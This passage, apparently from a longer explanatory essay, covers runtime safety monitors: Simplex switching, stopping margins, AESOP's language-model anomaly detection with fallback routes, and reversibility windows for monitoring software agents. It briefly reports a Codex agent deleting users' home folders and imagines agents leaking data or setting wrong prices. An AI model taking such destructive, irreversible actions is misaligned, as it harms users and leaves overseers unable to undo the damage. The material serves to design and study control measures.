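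Slowing down adds time to every trial, including those without a stop signal. In the earlier example of the race between going and stopping, responding 50 ms more slowly reduced failed stops from 50% to 31%. Over 100 trials, this adds 5 seconds. If 25 of the trials have a stop signal, the slowdown prevents about five failures, which is about one second of delay per failure prevented. If only one trial in 100 has a stop signal, preventing each failure takes about 26 seconds of delay.

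A pause adds delay only when something triggers it, so when reasons to stop are rare, pausing usually adds less delay overall than slowing down in advance. But a pause depends on a fast detector, while slowing down in advance also helps with dangers the detector would miss.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a standard engineering design for keeping an untrusted policy safe. Its advanced controller performs well but has no safety proof, so a decision module watches the system and, when necessary, switches to a less capable baseline controller that engineers have proved safe. In the terms used for AI monitors, the advanced controller is the policy, the baseline controller is the fallback and the decision module is the monitor.

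The decision module must switch before anything has gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between admissible and recoverable states. A state is *admissible* if it satisfies all the safety constraints. It is *recoverable* if the baseline controller can keep the system in recoverable states from that point on. The car is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one. The module also needs a margin because it checks only at intervals. Engineers often base this margin on the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time between checks.

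For a robot driving towards an obstacle, the margin follows from two distances. Until the monitor has reached its verdict, the robot keeps moving at speed v, so a monitor with latency L uses up a distance of vL. The robot then brakes at a constant rate a. It takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The monitor must therefore start its check when the obstacle is at least this far away:

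d = vL + v²/(2a)

At 2 m/s, with a latency of 3 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the robot travels 6 m before it starts braking and 1 m while braking, so it needs 7 m to stop. At 0.5 m/s it needs about 1.6 m. The table compares ways to reduce this stopping distance.

| Approach | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Drive at 2 m/s until the verdict | 7.0 m |
| The same, with brakes twice as strong | 6.5 m |
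| The same, with a monitor twice as fast | 4.0 m |
| Drive at 2 m/s, but slow to 0.5 m/s at an alarm | 2.3 m |
| Always drive at 0.5 m/s | 1.6 m |

Better brakes hardly help, because most of the 7 m is covered while waiting to brake. With these figures, the waiting distance is longer than the braking distance at any speed below 12 m/s.

The fourth row shows the engineering equivalent of a pause, assuming that a fast detector raises an alarm within 0.1 seconds and the slow monitor then takes its full 3 seconds. A robot that always drives slowly needs only 0.7 m less, but it takes four times as long over every journey.

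L has to be the longest time the monitor might take. If the monitor usually takes 3 seconds but sometimes 5, the robot in the first row needs 11 m of distance, and more if the obstacle is moving towards it.

### How late a fast monitor can leave it

A wide margin is safe, but it makes the monitor intervene when the policy would have succeeded anyway. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the designers of a collision-avoidance system for F-16 fighter jets handled this problem. Here, the pilot is the policy. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it level and pulls up.

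In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Cockpit warnings and the instructor's shouted commands had no effect. The system then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out how late the system could act. The designers concluded that pilots would not consider an intervention a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. False alarms mattered a great deal, since one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

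This system can wait so long because its manoeuvre is already chosen and it can quickly calculate whether that manoeuvre will still work. A monitor that has to reason about an unfamiliar situation can't leave its check until the last 1.5 seconds.

### AESOP

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, combined a pause with a guarantee that the fallbacks stay within reach. They compare their system, AESOP, to a driver who is startled by something unusual and lifts a foot from the accelerator to gain time to think. On a delivery drone, it works as follows:

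1. Before deployment, the drone records ordinary scenes. Software describes each scene in words, and a small language model turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for scenes with similar meanings.
2. In flight, a fast detector compares the vector of the current scene, e, with each stored vector eᵢ. The simplest anomaly score is s = −max cos(e, eᵢ), which is high if the scene resembles none of the stored ones. The detector raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold, such as one that 95% of ordinary scenes stay below.
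3. The alarm starts a large language model, which receives the description and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a field. It decides whether the drone should carry on or use one of the fallbacks. The designers assume that it replies within K time steps.
4. Meanwhile, a planner repeatedly computes one route to the goal and one to each available fallback. The fallback routes must be identical until the reply is due, so the drone can't pass the turn-off to any of them while it waits. This usually makes it slow down.
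5. When the reply comes, the drone either resumes its flight or commits to the chosen fallback.

Sinha and colleagues proved that, with this design, if the planner can find a route to at least one fallback at the start, the drone never violates its physical and safety constraints and can always reach at least one fallback. They also proved that if the language model picks one of the fallbacks that were available at the alarm, the drone will be there T + 1 time steps after the alarm and can stay there, where T is how far ahead the planner looks.

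The theorem assumes that the language model always replies in time, that the planner's model of the drone's motion is accurate, and that the drone can remain at each fallback indefinitely. It doesn't assume or prove that the detector notices the danger or that the language model makes a good choice.

### What the experiments tested

The researchers simulated 500 flights in which something dangerous appeared at a random moment, and allowed the language model 1.5 seconds to reply. AESOP reached the fallback the model chose in all 500. A planner that looked for a fallback route only after the reply succeeded in 15%. Another planner kept fallback routes ready but flew on as normal until the reply came, and it succeeded in 23%. Its routes had often changed by then, and the fallback the model chose was no longer reachable.

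The comparison shows how much the waiting time matters, since the second planner lacked only an allowance for it. The 100% figure is less informative, because the simulation met the theorem's assumptions. It also measures only whether the drone reached the chosen fallback, which could have been the wrong choice.

On a real drone, the fast steps took about 0.05 seconds in total. When a new object on the ground, a keyboard, set off the detector, the drone slowed down. The language model judged the keyboard harmless, and the drone sped up again. The drone went to a second landing box when another drone was already on the first, and hovered in a holding zone when both were occupied.

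GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average to reply in these tests, and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds when it reasoned step by step. The drone flew at up to 1 m/s, so at full speed it would have covered about 19 m before GPT-4 replied.

Sinha and colleagues set K, the time limit for a reply, to 4.3 seconds because 95% of 500 test queries finished within that time. No reply came late during the flights, but if 5% of replies are late, the chance of at least one late reply in 20 alarms is about 64%. The theorem doesn't cover late replies, and the researchers leave choosing an automatic fallback after a timeout to future work.

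### Preparing the answer in advance

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes an older design that always keeps a complete safe plan in storage and uses it when a check is late. The untrusted policy proposes a command, and a second controller extends it into a sequence that ends in a safe state, such as a car stopped at the side of the road. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

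The system therefore stays safe even if both controllers are faulty, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only safe ones. In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 aircraft across a circle, and two aircraft collided. With the stored plans, all 15 crossed without coming within 1,500 feet of one another. The module needs an accurate model of how the system moves, which is easier to build for an aircraft than for the effects of a shell command.

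More recent systems also do the slow work before an alarm. Ganai and colleagues, including some of AESOP's designers, presented FORTRESS in 2025. It uses slow models during normal operation to identify fallback destinations and anticipate what could go wrong, so when an alarm comes, it only has to plan a route. This helps with dangers that the slow models anticipated, or similar ones.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, applied the same principle to the decision module of a ground robot. If the module underestimates the set of recoverable states, it switches away from the better controller too early. Computing that set accurately while the robot drives takes too long. The researchers therefore did most of the computation beforehand and gave the robot several fallback controllers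 to choose from. The module's decisions then took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst. Even the worst case was less than a tenth of the time between the robot's actions.

### Reversibility gives software agents time

For a software agent, a recoverable state is one from which someone can still undo the harm. If an agent permanently deletes a folder, the state is no longer recoverable once the command has run. If the system moves the folder to a recycle bin instead, the monitor may have 30 days to respond. Several ordinary software features give a monitor more time in this way.

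| Measure | What the system does | The time runs out when |
|---|---|---|
| Staged deletion | Moves files to a holding area | Something empties the holding area |
| Drafts | Lets the agent write messages but not send them | Someone sends the draft |
| Delayed sending | Holds outgoing messages for a set time | The set time ends |
| Snapshots | Saves a copy before the agent makes changes | Something deletes the copy |

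A snapshot stored outside `$HOME` could have restored the folder for the Codex users whose `$HOME` the agent deleted. The agent must also be unable to delete snapshots or empty the holding area, because otherwise one more mistake could make all the earlier ones impossible to undo.

The robot's margin has a counterpart in time. The system must keep a harmful action reversible for at least

H = W + L + R

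where W is the wait until the check begins, L is the time until someone or something acts on the verdict, and R is the time it takes to undo the action. If a concurrent monitor can recall an email within 10 seconds, holding mail for one minute is plenty. But if a monitor like OpenAI's reviews an eight-hour session within 30 minutes of its end, an action at the start must stay reversible for eight and a half hours, plus the time to undo it. If the monitor raises an alert on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday morning, the system needs almost three days.

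Only irreversible actions need to wait for a check, because the monitor can check reversible ones afterward. In the earlier example of an agent and a slow monitor, making all 100 actions wait lengthened the task from less than 7 minutes to more than 23. If only three of the actions are irreversible and only those wait, the task takes just over 7 minutes. A concurrent monitor can check the other 97 while the agent keeps working. It will sometimes be a few actions behind, but someone can also undo the actions taken in the meantime.

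The hard part is recognising which actions are irreversible. A list of dangerous commands isn't enough, as the earlier `make` example shows, so it is safer to treat an action as irreversible unless there is a tested way to undo it. A system can also give the agent a separate copy of the project without network access, and have the monitor compare the copy with the original before any changes take effect. The monitor then has as long as it needs, although the user has to wait for the result.

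Actions can also become irreversible while the monitor is still checking them. If an agent enters the wrong price on a shop's website, someone can correct it a minute later, but customers may already have ordered. Restoring a snapshot removes any good work that people have done since it was taken, and it can't take back information that an agent has sent to a stranger. The owner can change a leaked password, but can't make a leaked photograph or trade secret private again.

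### When pausing does not help

If the fast detector misses a danger, the slow monitor gets no extra time. In a driving simulation with scenes such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, AESOP's small language model detected 69% of the anomalies and a larger one detected 95%, both with a false alarm rate of 5%. The larger model took about 0.3 seconds longer, which would add only about 0.6 m to the robot's margin at 2 m/s.

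These figures apply when the scene descriptions are correct. With descriptions from the vision software, accuracy was at most about 70%, although Sinha and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulator's artificial images.

The slow reasoner makes errors too. In a text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. A robot that combined the larger detector's 95% with GPT-4's 89% would respond to about 85% of dangers, or about 61% with the smaller detector. Even a planner with a perfect score can't raise either figure. An anomaly detector can also miss familiar kinds of danger, much as a conflict signal misses confident errors.

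Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but causes more pauses. If a detector checks 10 scenes a second and flags 5% of the ordinary ones, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Successive scenes are alike, so the false alarms would probably come in clusters, but the robot would still spend much of its time slowing down.

False alarms are more common in new surroundings. The false alarm rate of a detector that worked directly from images rose from 5% to 57% when the stored scenes came from other routes. Frequent alarms matter less if a slow stage can quickly release harmless actions, as in auto mode.

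A pause can also do harm. A car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash, and an agent that pauses halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The F-16 system puts "do no harm" ahead of preventing collisions, so it doesn't intervene during landing or aerial refuelling. What the system pauses also matters. The exchange's pause in the Flash Crash stopped trades but let traders place new orders, whereas Uber's one-second delay held back braking while the car kept driving.

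Many settings have no known safe fallback. AESOP's designers have to specify the fallbacks in advance, and its proof holds only if the drone can stay in a fallback indefinitely. A landed drone can, but one hovering in a holding zone will eventually run out of battery, which the planner's model leaves out. Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so designers may have them fly in circles, which is safe only while the fuel lasts. The right fallback is even less clear for an agent defending a network against an attack, since both continuing and stopping could be disastrous. Pausing gives the monitor more time to choose, but the harm may grow in the meantime.
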